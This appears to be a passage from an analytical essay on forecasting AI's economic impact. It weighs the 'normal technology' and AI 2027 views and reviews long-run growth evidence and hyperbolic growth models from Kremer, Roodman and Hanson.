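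Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, where most tools for predicting outcomes still use decades-old statistics. The AI Futures Project replies that such institutions are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will determine the pace of change. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. This is a serious objection to the comparison with electricity, because the productivity surge David and Wright describe came when most industries had changed, while an AI company that automated its own research would not have to wait for anyone else.

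The group notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It infers that self-driving cars have taken so long to develop because current AI needs so much data, and that future systems may need much less. This is a good reply about learning time, but it is weaker on the other delays, since regulators and insurers would still want evidence about a car that had learned in twenty hours.

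Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they do not see self-improvement as the point of disagreement. They think it would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote, however, they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

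I think their answer works for some obstacles better than others. A trial that follows patients for five years will take five years, however capable its designer is. But better AI might shorten a five-year wait for a permit by helping the applicant prepare the application and the official check it. The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to help reduce this kind of delay. So a forecaster has to estimate how much of the delay in a field comes from processes that nobody can speed up.

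The two sides also cite different evidence on doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent in 2023. The gap between the two surveys is so wide that they must have covered different uses or different groups of doctors. Neither figure shows whether hospitals had changed how they work.

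### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 both groups published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement. The most important for forecasting concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually, because when it automates one task, something else will become the bottleneck. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

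This narrows the dispute largely to whether strong AGI is coming soon. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed accept steam and electricity as a fair guide to AI's near future, although they think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. They gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the years by which they thought strong AGI had an even chance of existing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn through use in the real world, which takes time.

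Both sides agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Both also thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, so high test scores alone would not settle much between them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such scores as weak evidence about real work, while *AI 2027* gives more weight to a few tests of AI research skills.

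### Who is using AI, and how much

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude and so has an interest in the matter, reports that 40 per cent of US employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that the internet took around five to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has spread faster among American adults than the personal computer or the internet did. At one elite college, 80 per cent of students were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) attributes this partly to students already having the devices they needed and being able to use AI for free.

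Generative AI is easy to try, which helps explain how quickly it spread but also makes the comparison with the personal computer less fair. Someone who bought a computer in 1983 had spent a lot of money and probably meant to use it, whereas someone who tries a free chatbot once can count as a user. In a survey from August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people got about 25 per cent more done in each hour they used it. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is true of shopping, but a technology that reorganises work should eventually take up a good deal of working time.

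ChatGPT's user numbers are also easy to misread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the slower growth of Facebook, Netflix and others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social networks are of little use until other people have joined, and that Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Growth later picked up again, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

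How people use ChatGPT matters more than how many use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Their use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the right kind of model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite the low figure as evidence of slow diffusion. But the later rise shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier with one change to its product, whereas the factories that adopted electricity could not all have changed their layouts overnight.

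Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that use by US firms was growing steadily but remained concentrated in a small minority of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives rates of use of 18 per cent in the information sector and 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. Firms were also slower than workers to take up electricity and the personal computer, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*.

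A slow start among firms need not mean that AI will spread more slowly than electricity did. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months and continued along an S-curve towards 100 per cent. It would pass 50 per cent a little over three years later, and 80 per cent less than four years after that. Electric motors took about ten years to go from half of factory power to nearly 80 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the assumed figures. If the share had risen only to 20 per cent in those eight months, the step from 50 to 80 per cent would take about seven years. The two measures also differ, since a firm may count as a user of AI if it uses it for a single task, whereas electricity's share of factory power rose only as motors took over the machines.

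## The case that the modern pace is the exception

Steam, electricity and computers all belong to the last 250 years. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so a forecaster who compares AI only with those three technologies leaves out more than 99.9 per cent of the human past. The strongest argument against the stability heuristic is that the omitted period was very different from the present. If so, growth of 2 per cent a year started at some point and may well end, and a forecaster needs another reason to treat it as normal.

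### How slowly technology used to change

Max Roser's timeline of technology for Our World in Data starts with the first stone tools, about 3.4 million years ago. The date comes from two fossilised bones in Ethiopia with marks from someone cutting off the flesh and breaking into the marrow. Our ancestors then took roughly 2.4 million years to control fire. Roser drew this part of the timeline as a spiral, with 200,000 years to each turn, so fire appears after 12 turns. He unrolled the spiral for the last 12,000 years to make room for farming, writing and the wheel, even though thousands of years separate them, and stretched the line again from 1800.

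If the 3.4 million years were compressed into one calendar year, people would begin controlling fire in mid-September and farming on 30 December. Everything since 1800 would happen in the last 35 minutes. The 66 years from the first flight to the Moon landing would take ten minutes.

Karnofsky noticed similar crowding in *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, a history that begins in 4 million BC. Of its 654 pages, 553 cover the years after 1500. He grants that such books may favour the recent past, but doubts that this explains much of the pattern.

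Evidence about prehistory is thin, but even rough estimates show that change was slow. An American today uses about 230,000 kilocalories of energy a day, mostly as fuel. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the historian Ian Morris puts the figure for the earliest modern humans at 4,000 to 6,000. If they had used anything like the modern amount, archaeologists would have found their cities. Population must also have grown far more slowly than 0.1 per cent a year during most of prehistory, because at that rate it would have become about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 years.

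There were local exceptions. About 32,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers at Sungir, near Moscow, buried some of their dead in clothes covered with thousands of hand-drilled beads. The graves also held mammoth tusks that had taken hundreds of hours to straighten. Morris says that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would assume they belonged to a society with a powerful chief. He thinks that hunting was unusually easy in such places, and that the rich burials stopped when the ice age ended and the herds dispersed.

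### Living standards before and after 1800

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for measures of human wellbeing that go back to 1000 BC. He chose life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people who live in a democracy. All six stayed nearly flat until about 1800 and then improved steeply.

Before 1800, life expectancy probably ranged between 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, ranged between about 90 and 200 before 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Even if output per person had risen from 90 to 200 over the 2,800 years before 1800, it would have grown by less than 0.03 per cent a year, compared with about 2.3 per cent a year during the 20th century.

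Muehlhauser includes war-making capacity as a measure of wellbeing because it stands for technology in general. A society that can drop bombs on the other side of the world within hours can also fly people and goods there. Wars have also left unusually good evidence, since rulers liked to record them.

No other event in recorded history had a comparable effect on these measures. By Muehlhauser's estimate, the Black Death killed nearly 10 per cent of the world's population, yet life expectancy soon recovered. The Second World War made only a small kink in the rise of world population. Farming may have changed human life as much as industry did, but people adopted it before there were written records.

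Some of the early data are weak. Muehlhauser drew a gently rising line for life expectancy and extreme poverty before the 19th century, based on what historians generally believe. His figures for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West, and he found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life. He also assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the later gains, which he thinks may be wrong. His main finding holds despite these problems. Output per person rose more than 30-fold after 1800, so the contrast with earlier centuries would remain even if the ancient figures were wrong by a factor of two.

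The measures are a better guide to living standards than to technology. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose income estimates Muehlhauser used, quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who argues that population growth kept incomes flat before the Industrial Revolution even though technology was improving. A better plough would have produced more food, more children would have survived, and the larger population would eventually have brought income per person back to where it started. People in 1700 knew how to do many things that people in 1000 BC did not, but most of them were still about as poor.

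The shape of the charts also exaggerates the contrast. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, accepts that the gains were enormous but questions how sharp the turn was. On an ordinary scale, Morris's charts show almost nothing happening until about 1800, when the lines shoot up. On a ratio scale, he found that development had been rising very slowly for thousands of years. The modern pace is still exceptional, but it followed slow growth rather than none. It may even be part of a longer acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* finds the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend, though AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude.

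### Why 2 per cent growth cannot last for ever

Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On* uses this history to make an argument about the future. It charts the size of the world economy twice from the same data. The chart that starts in 1950 shows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which a reader naturally extends. The chart that starts in 5000 BC shows a line that steepens until it is nearly vertical, and how to continue it is much less obvious. The first chart covers about 1 per cent of the period in the second.

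He then asks how long the economy could keep growing by 2 per cent a year. At that rate it would double every 35 years, so in 8,200 years it would double about 234 times and reach about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.

To see whether this is possible, Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in our galaxy. To avoid undercounting, he divides the highest estimate he could find of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, and gets 5.4 × 10^69. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Leaving the galaxy would not solve the problem, because even light could not reach another one in 8,200 years.

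Karnofsky cites a similar calculation for energy that reaches a limit sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, people would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500.

An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. Karnofsky infers that this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, since only about 82 more centuries could grow at today's rate.

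### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

If growth cannot continue at its present rate, it must slow down, speed up until it reaches a limit, or end in disaster. Karnofsky calls these outcomes stagnation, explosion and collapse.

In stagnation, people gradually run out of new ideas and resources, and politics turns to dividing up an economy that no longer grows. In an explosion, a technology such as advanced AI greatly increases the number of minds working on research, and growth accelerates until it approaches physical limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills everyone or leaves civilisation unable to regain today's rate of growth.

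Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the most likely of the three, because growth has sped up over the long run. The third has no historical example on a world scale. Muehlhauser found no event in recorded history that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within three decades, so past disasters cannot be used to estimate how large one would have to be to reverse the gains since 1800. He would begin to worry seriously at about 15 per cent, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary.

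People who ignore all three outcomes may be biased towards the status quo. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* makes this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of AI smarter than people. They accept that the rule "nothing ever happens" works very well most of the time but, referring to Alexander's essay on such rules, point out that it fails at some of the most important moments in history. As a remedy, they suggest looking at a chart of measures like Muehlhauser's.

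Yudkowsky and Soares add that each new source of change has been fast by the standards of the one before. Life transformed the Earth faster than geological processes had, humans transformed it faster than evolution had, and industry transformed it faster than earlier human activity had. They expect thinking machines to be the next case. They are confident that the distant future will be strange, but they consider the timing an open question.

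Morris reached a similar view from the historical record. For his book *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), he built an index of development from measures such as energy use, city size and military power. The index rose by about 900 points between the ice age and today. When he extended the recent trend for another century, the index reached about 5,000, which would mean over four times as much change in 100 years as in the previous 15,000. He thinks the least likely future is one in which things "stay basically the same".

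This comparison is less startling than it sounds, because Morris's projection is consistent with steady growth. To go from 900 to 5,000 in a century, the index has to grow by about 1.7 per cent a year. Anything that grows at that rate will add more in the next century than in all of its earlier history, so someone who used such an index in 1900 could have said the same about the 20th century.

He has a stronger argument for his claim that the world economy could not become 30 times bigger without profound changes. Hunter-gatherers could not have expanded their economy 30-fold by hunting and gathering more. They had to settle in villages, work in fields and, in time, obey kings.

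Many of Morris's fellow historians do not consider this kind of forecasting serious work. He says their scepticism is partly reasonable, given how badly historians have done when advising governments about the future.

### Does a distant limit matter for 2050?

A forecaster can learn very little about the next 24 years from a limit 82 centuries away. Even after a century of 2 per cent growth, the economy would be only about seven times its present size, far short of 10^70 times. A forecaster who knows only that this growth must end within 8,200 years, and thinks it equally likely to end in any of them, should put the chance of it ending by 2050 at about 0.3 per cent. With the 2,500-year energy limit, the chance is about 1 per cent.

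The short history of modern growth is better evidence. Suppose she assumes instead that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the modern growth era, and that the era began in 1800. The era is then 226 years old, and it will end by 2050 only if more than 90 per cent of it has already passed. The chance of that is about 10 per cent, and the chance that the era ends within a century is about 30 per cent. This estimate is crude, because she knows a good deal about the economy besides its age, and it combines all three of Karnofsky's outcomes. But it suggests that, for this century, the argument of *This Can't Go On* depends mostly on its first half, the comparison of the two charts, and very little on the point about atoms.

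### Growth without more atoms

Many readers of Karnofsky's essay objected that economic growth is growth in value, which need not use more material. A better song, for example, may need no more atoms than a worse one. *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023) quotes the economist Paul Romer's reason to think ideas will not run out. From about a hundred chemical elements, Romer counts over 94 million recipes that combine four, more than 9 billion that combine five, and more recipes that combine ten than there have been seconds since the Big Bang.

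Karnofsky (2021) accepts in his reply, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, that an economy could in principle grow this way, and asks what it would be like. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year.

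A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this galaxy would be worth about 3 × 10^77 times today's economy. (Karnofsky's figures are ten times too high because of an error in the number of seconds, but this barely affects the argument.) At 2 per cent growth a year, the economy would reach that size in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years, each atom's year would have to be about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

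Karnofsky says that this is not a proof, and that 2 per cent growth for 10,000 years remains possible in theory. He asks why anyone would expect it when the trend is only a couple of centuries old. I think his reply works against the idea that growth can continue for ever, because even if the number of possible recipes is vast, the number of valuable ones may not be, and research has already become much less productive. But the objection still holds over shorter periods, because his reply doesn't rule out another few centuries of 2 per cent annual growth, mostly from making better things with the same materials.

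### The same history also supports a slowdown

The fact that modern growth is exceptional could be a reason to expect it to fade rather than accelerate. The introduction to a debate on Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the view that growth will return to its long-run average. In *Degrowth, Not Efficiency, Is What Matters* (2021), published in Cato Unbound, Giorgos Kallis, who wants rich countries to shrink their economies deliberately, starts from the same premise as Karnofsky. He argues that 200 years of industrial civilisation are too few to show what the next few centuries will bring, just as a European in 1938 would have been wrong to expect things to improve soon because people had been living longer for a century. Naudé calls the growth of the last 0.08 per cent of human history an anomaly and concludes that a collapse is inevitable.

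Earlier bursts of growth give some support to these views. Morris says that the Roman Empire, and Song China a thousand years later, each became about as developed as a farming economy could be. Neither industrialised, and the Mediterranean took many centuries to regain its Roman level of development. Other regions could carry on after those failures, but he worries that a collapse today would affect every region because the world economy is now so connected.

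People who predict collapse have to explain why earlier warnings failed. A correspondent raises this objection in Do the Math's *Two Murphys, Part 2* (2026), citing Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on the history blog ACOUP, explains his mistake. Britain's population was growing very fast when Malthus wrote, because death rates had fallen while birth rates had hardly changed. He mistook this growth for a general law, but such a burst has so far happened only once in each society that has had one. By the same reasoning, 2 per cent growth may also belong to a single transition.

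How far back a forecaster looks also affects whether she expects growth to speed up or slow down. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris, points out that growth has sped up over the last 10,000 years, while many economists who look at the last 100 see technology improving more slowly after 1970 than before. Morris replies that those economists are looking at the richest countries, and that Japan, Korea and China have since grown at up to 10 per cent a year. That is true, but it was largely catch-up growth, which does not show that growth is speeding up at the technological frontier. Morris also thinks a lasting standstill is impossible, because people who stopped inventing would still be burning coal and oil and would eventually face a collapse. Even if he is right, stagnation could easily last until 2050.

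Given the long record, forecasters therefore have good reason to consider a wider range of growth rates, including rates well below 2 per cent. To judge whether faster or slower growth is more likely, they need evidence about what is driving growth now, such as whether AI can do the work of researchers.

### Nearly every generation was right to expect little change

The long period of slow change also supports the stability heuristic. At 25 years to a generation, there have been about 12,000 generations of modern humans, only nine of them since 1800. In almost all the others, people were right, like the peasant of 1300, to expect their grandchildren to live much as they did. Even farming took a few thousand years to spread, so most people who lived through the change would have noticed little of it.

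The same is partly true of the Industrial Revolution. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* reports that economic historians now regard it as slow, with the famous inventions confined at first to a few small industries. Suppose someone in 1800 had predicted no growth in world output per person for the next 24 years. If output per person started at 200 and grew evenly to 300 by 1850, then by 1824 it was about a fifth higher than she had predicted. She would have missed the start of the largest change in recorded history, but her error after 24 years would have been fairly small. The same forecast extended to 200 years would have been enormously wrong.

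This is somewhat reassuring for a forecaster looking only as far as 2050, unless the next transition is much faster, as Morris expects. Farming took thousands of years to transform human life and industry took one or two centuries, and he thinks the change now under way will take a couple of generations. But he is relying on only two completed transitions, and the third depends on what AI will be able to do, a subject on which he says he is not an expert.

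## Whether growth has been speeding up throughout history

Morris treats farming and industry as two separate transitions. Other writers see them as parts of one acceleration running through most of history. If they are right, a forecaster who trusts the long record should expect growth to speed up again, and the steady 2 per cent of the past 150 years is a poor guide to future growth.

World economic growth accelerated for nearly two thousand years and then stopped accelerating, according to figures in *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The post lists how long the world economy took to double each time since the year 1. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the following ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer when Christiano wrote.

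### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation for the acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough, but inventing the design takes the same effort whether ten farmers copy it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

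Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. He writes output as

output = *A* × *P*^α

where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is population and the amount of land is fixed. A reasonable value for α is two thirds. Because α is less than 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Suppose better crops double *A*. As with the better plough, population then grows until income per person is back where it started. That happens when there are eight times as many people, since output is then 2 × 8^(2/3) = 8 times as large. Population is therefore proportional to the cube of technology, and its percentage growth rate is three times as high. If *c* is a constant that measures how inventive each person is, the two assumptions give:

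growth rate of *A* = *c* × *P*

growth rate of *P* = 3*c* × *P*

Kremer's main prediction is that while people live near subsistence, a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. More people produce more ideas, those ideas make it possible to feed more people, and each round takes less time than the last.

He tested the prediction on estimates of world population that go back a million years. The table gives some of them, with the average growth rate from each date to the next one in his data.

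| Year | World population (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 |

Population growth did not always rise with population size. Growth was slower just after AD 1 than a thousand years earlier, and the Mongol conquests and the Black Death stopped it between 1200 and 1400. Over the whole series, though, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Kremer acknowledges that the most recent observations dominate the simplest version of this calculation. When he gave more weight to the longer periods, he still found a clear relationship in the data from 4000 BC onwards.

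### Regions cut off after the ice age

Population and growth both rose, but this does not show that one caused the other, because many things changed over the same period. Kremer therefore looked for something closer to an experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded several land bridges, which almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. People in these regions started with similar technology. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus sailed.

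The table shows population density around 1500, which Kremer uses as a sign of how many people each region's technology could feed. The last column gives the densities his formula predicts when he sets it to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
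| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. By Kremer's account, Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

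This is good evidence that very small, isolated groups struggle to invent things and even to keep the skills they have, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The Americas were more than six times as densely populated as Kremer predicted, and to match the Old World he needed population to have an effect about six times as strong as in his world data. A large landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce much the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

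### Why the formula reaches infinity

Kremer's equation is a case of hyperbolic growth, which is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. For an economy of size *Y*, the general formula is

*g* = *aY*^*b*

where *g* is the growth rate and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0, growth is steady. Kremer's equation has a *b* of 1, since he takes the growth rate to be proportional to size. Any value above 0 leads to infinity, and a few lines of algebra give the date.

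If *Y* grows at rate *g*, then *Y*^*b* grows at rate *b* × *g*, and so does *g* itself. In a short time *dt*, therefore, *g* rises by *b* × *g*² × *dt*. It follows that 1/*g* falls by the same amount, *b*, every year:

1/*g* = 1/*g*₀ − *bt*

Here *g*₀ is today's growth rate and *t* is the number of years from now. The right-hand side reaches zero, and *g* becomes infinite, when

*t* = 1 / (*b* × *g*₀)

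With *b* = 0.5 and growth of 3 per cent today, the economy would double infinitely many times within 1 / (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years, because each doubling would take about 71 per cent as long as the one before. The first would take 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. At a steady 3 per cent, the economy would be only about seven times its present size after 67 years.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must stop working by the date when it reaches infinity. The most famous example was a joke, but it used a serious method. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity in 2026, and they named the day as Friday 13 November.

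That date is now weeks away. With *b* at 1, the formula makes the growth rate equal to 1 divided by the number of years left. This gives about 1.5 per cent a year for 1960, when 66 years were left, and 100 per cent for one year before the date. According to Kremer's figures, population grew by 2 per cent a year during the 1960s, so for a few years it grew faster than the formula predicted. As Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the growth rate then peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

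### What the demographic transition did to the loop

Von Foerster's curve fit two thousand years of data well but failed within a decade. Kremer's fuller model explains why. In the simple version of his model, population adjusts at once to whatever technology can support. In reality, people take decades to raise children, which limits how fast a population can grow. As long as technology improved slowly, births kept up and most people stayed poor. Once technology improved faster than the population could grow, income per person began to rise.

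In poor societies, higher incomes mean that more children survive, but as incomes rise further, parents tend to have fewer children. Economists have suggested several reasons for this shift to smaller families, known as the demographic transition, including longer schooling and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time raising a child. The transition broke the link in Kremer's loop between output and population. New ideas continued to raise output, but higher output no longer produced more people.

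Once population stops growing, technological progress depends on how hard it is to find new ideas. In Kremer's simple version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so a large population that has stopped growing keeps improving technology at a high but constant rate. Kremer also considers a version from Charles Jones, in which ideas get harder to find. Growth stops accelerating in both versions once population levels off, but in Jones's it also fades, as it would if research effort stopped rising.

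AI Impacts also argues in *Historical economic growth trends* that people alone could not drive explosive growth, because a population that doubled much faster than every 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in fertility. It adds that this limit might not apply if machines could do people's work.

The demographic transition is the best single reason to distrust a simple extension of the historical curve, because it removes the population growth that is supposed to have produced the curve. Anyone who still expects acceleration needs to explain what will replace the extra people.

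### Roodman's simulated histories

David Roodman's answer is investment. He studied long-run growth for the funder Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether the pattern of past growth could help predict the future. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it was a better measure than population of how much a society can innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

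In the 1950s, economists developed a growth theory in which technology improves at a fixed, unexplained rate. The theory's prediction of steady growth follows from that assumption. Roodman instead assumes that people invest part of their output in technology, as they do in factories and education.

He illustrates the effect with an economy in which labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1, as does output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which adds 4 to each factor and so triples it, from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up from fourfold to ninefold per generation without any special assumption about births.

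Earlier researchers had mostly fitted smooth curves to history and treated plagues and wars as errors around them. Roodman built a stochastic model, in which random shocks are part of the process and affect everything that comes later. A plague in one century leaves fewer resources for the next, and an early invention can lead to others sooner. He used the model to simulate history from 10,000 BC many times. In one of his first 20 runs the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. When compared with 10,000 runs, the real economy stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

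When he started the simulations from 2019 instead, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. The chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69. These figures greatly overstate the certainty of the forecast, because they include random events and errors in fitting the model but not the possibility that it is the wrong kind of model.

Roodman fitted a growth model to the data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The same test for 1870 and 1913 put output above the 90th percentile, which suggests that growth in the 19th century broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, output has been near the bottom of the simulated range, because growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

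This recent shortfall greatly affects the date. Roodman estimates *b* at about 0.55. For a curve with that value to reach infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5 per cent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, the formula gives a date around 2070. The 2047 date therefore depends on the economy first returning to a curve it has been falling behind for decades.

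Roodman does not expect infinite output in any year. New inventions take time to spread, so real growth comes in finite steps, though he thinks these could still be enormous, most plausibly because of AI. He also tried a version of his model in which production uses up natural resources, and the simulated economy grew explosively, exhausted the resources and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and that the range of possible futures is wide, including sharp falls and sharp rises.

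### Separate growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fits a different curve to similar data. He describes history as a series of growth modes, long periods that each have their own roughly constant growth rate. The table gives the version he prefers.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
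|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this account, a new way of living starts small inside the old economy and grows at its own faster rate. For thousands of years, a few farmers made little difference to the economy's total size. Once farming outgrew hunting, the whole economy grew at the farmers' pace. Hanson suggests that a new way of living may be able to begin only once the economy reaches a certain size, which would explain why people did not adopt it sooner.

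The date for industry looks odd because his formula makes the change from farming to industry very gradual. He also fitted a simpler version that adds the modes together. In that version, industry doubles every 15 years and takes over in 1903, but he needed an extra mode between farming and industry. That mode doubles every 58 years, and he found it hard to interpret.

Both versions fit the data much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of under 2 per cent compared with 10 per cent. Hanson's best hyperbola also reached infinity in 2004. However, some of the improvement in fit is automatic, because his versions have more adjustable numbers. A fairer test is to forecast years that were not used to fit the formula. Using only data up to 1900, Hanson found that his simpler version predicted a 35-fold rise in world output by 2000, and his preferred version predicted a 22-fold rise. The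 actual rise was 37-fold.

Hanson then considered how fast a further mode might grow. The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If growth sped up by a similar factor in the next mode, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In the final version of the paper, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" that such a mode might appear within the next century.

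Hanson's estimate of how fast the next growth mode would be rests on weak evidence, namely two earlier jumps between modes and a comparison with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. The timing is even less certain. If each mode enlarged the economy by the same factor before giving way to the next, the new one should have arrived by 1996. Other ways of measuring the time between modes gave Hanson dates between 2067 and 2120.

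Slow growth since he wrote is a problem for his preferred model of separate modes, as well as for a hyperbola. In his model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when world growth should be halfway between their two rates, at 5 to 6 per cent a year, and rising towards 11 or 12. Growth up to 2019 was only 3.7 per cent.

### How reliable the ancient figures are

Any curve fitted to the distant past relies on population estimates. Most of Kremer's come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong (1998) used much the same population figures to estimate world output, and estimated incomes before modern statistics by assuming a simple link between income and population growth. Hanson (2000) then used DeLong's series. These studies largely reuse the same guesses, so they cannot confirm one another.

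In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for the whole period from 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at newer archaeological data, such as radiocarbon dates, and found that the best of it fit continuous acceleration slightly worse than it fit other patterns.

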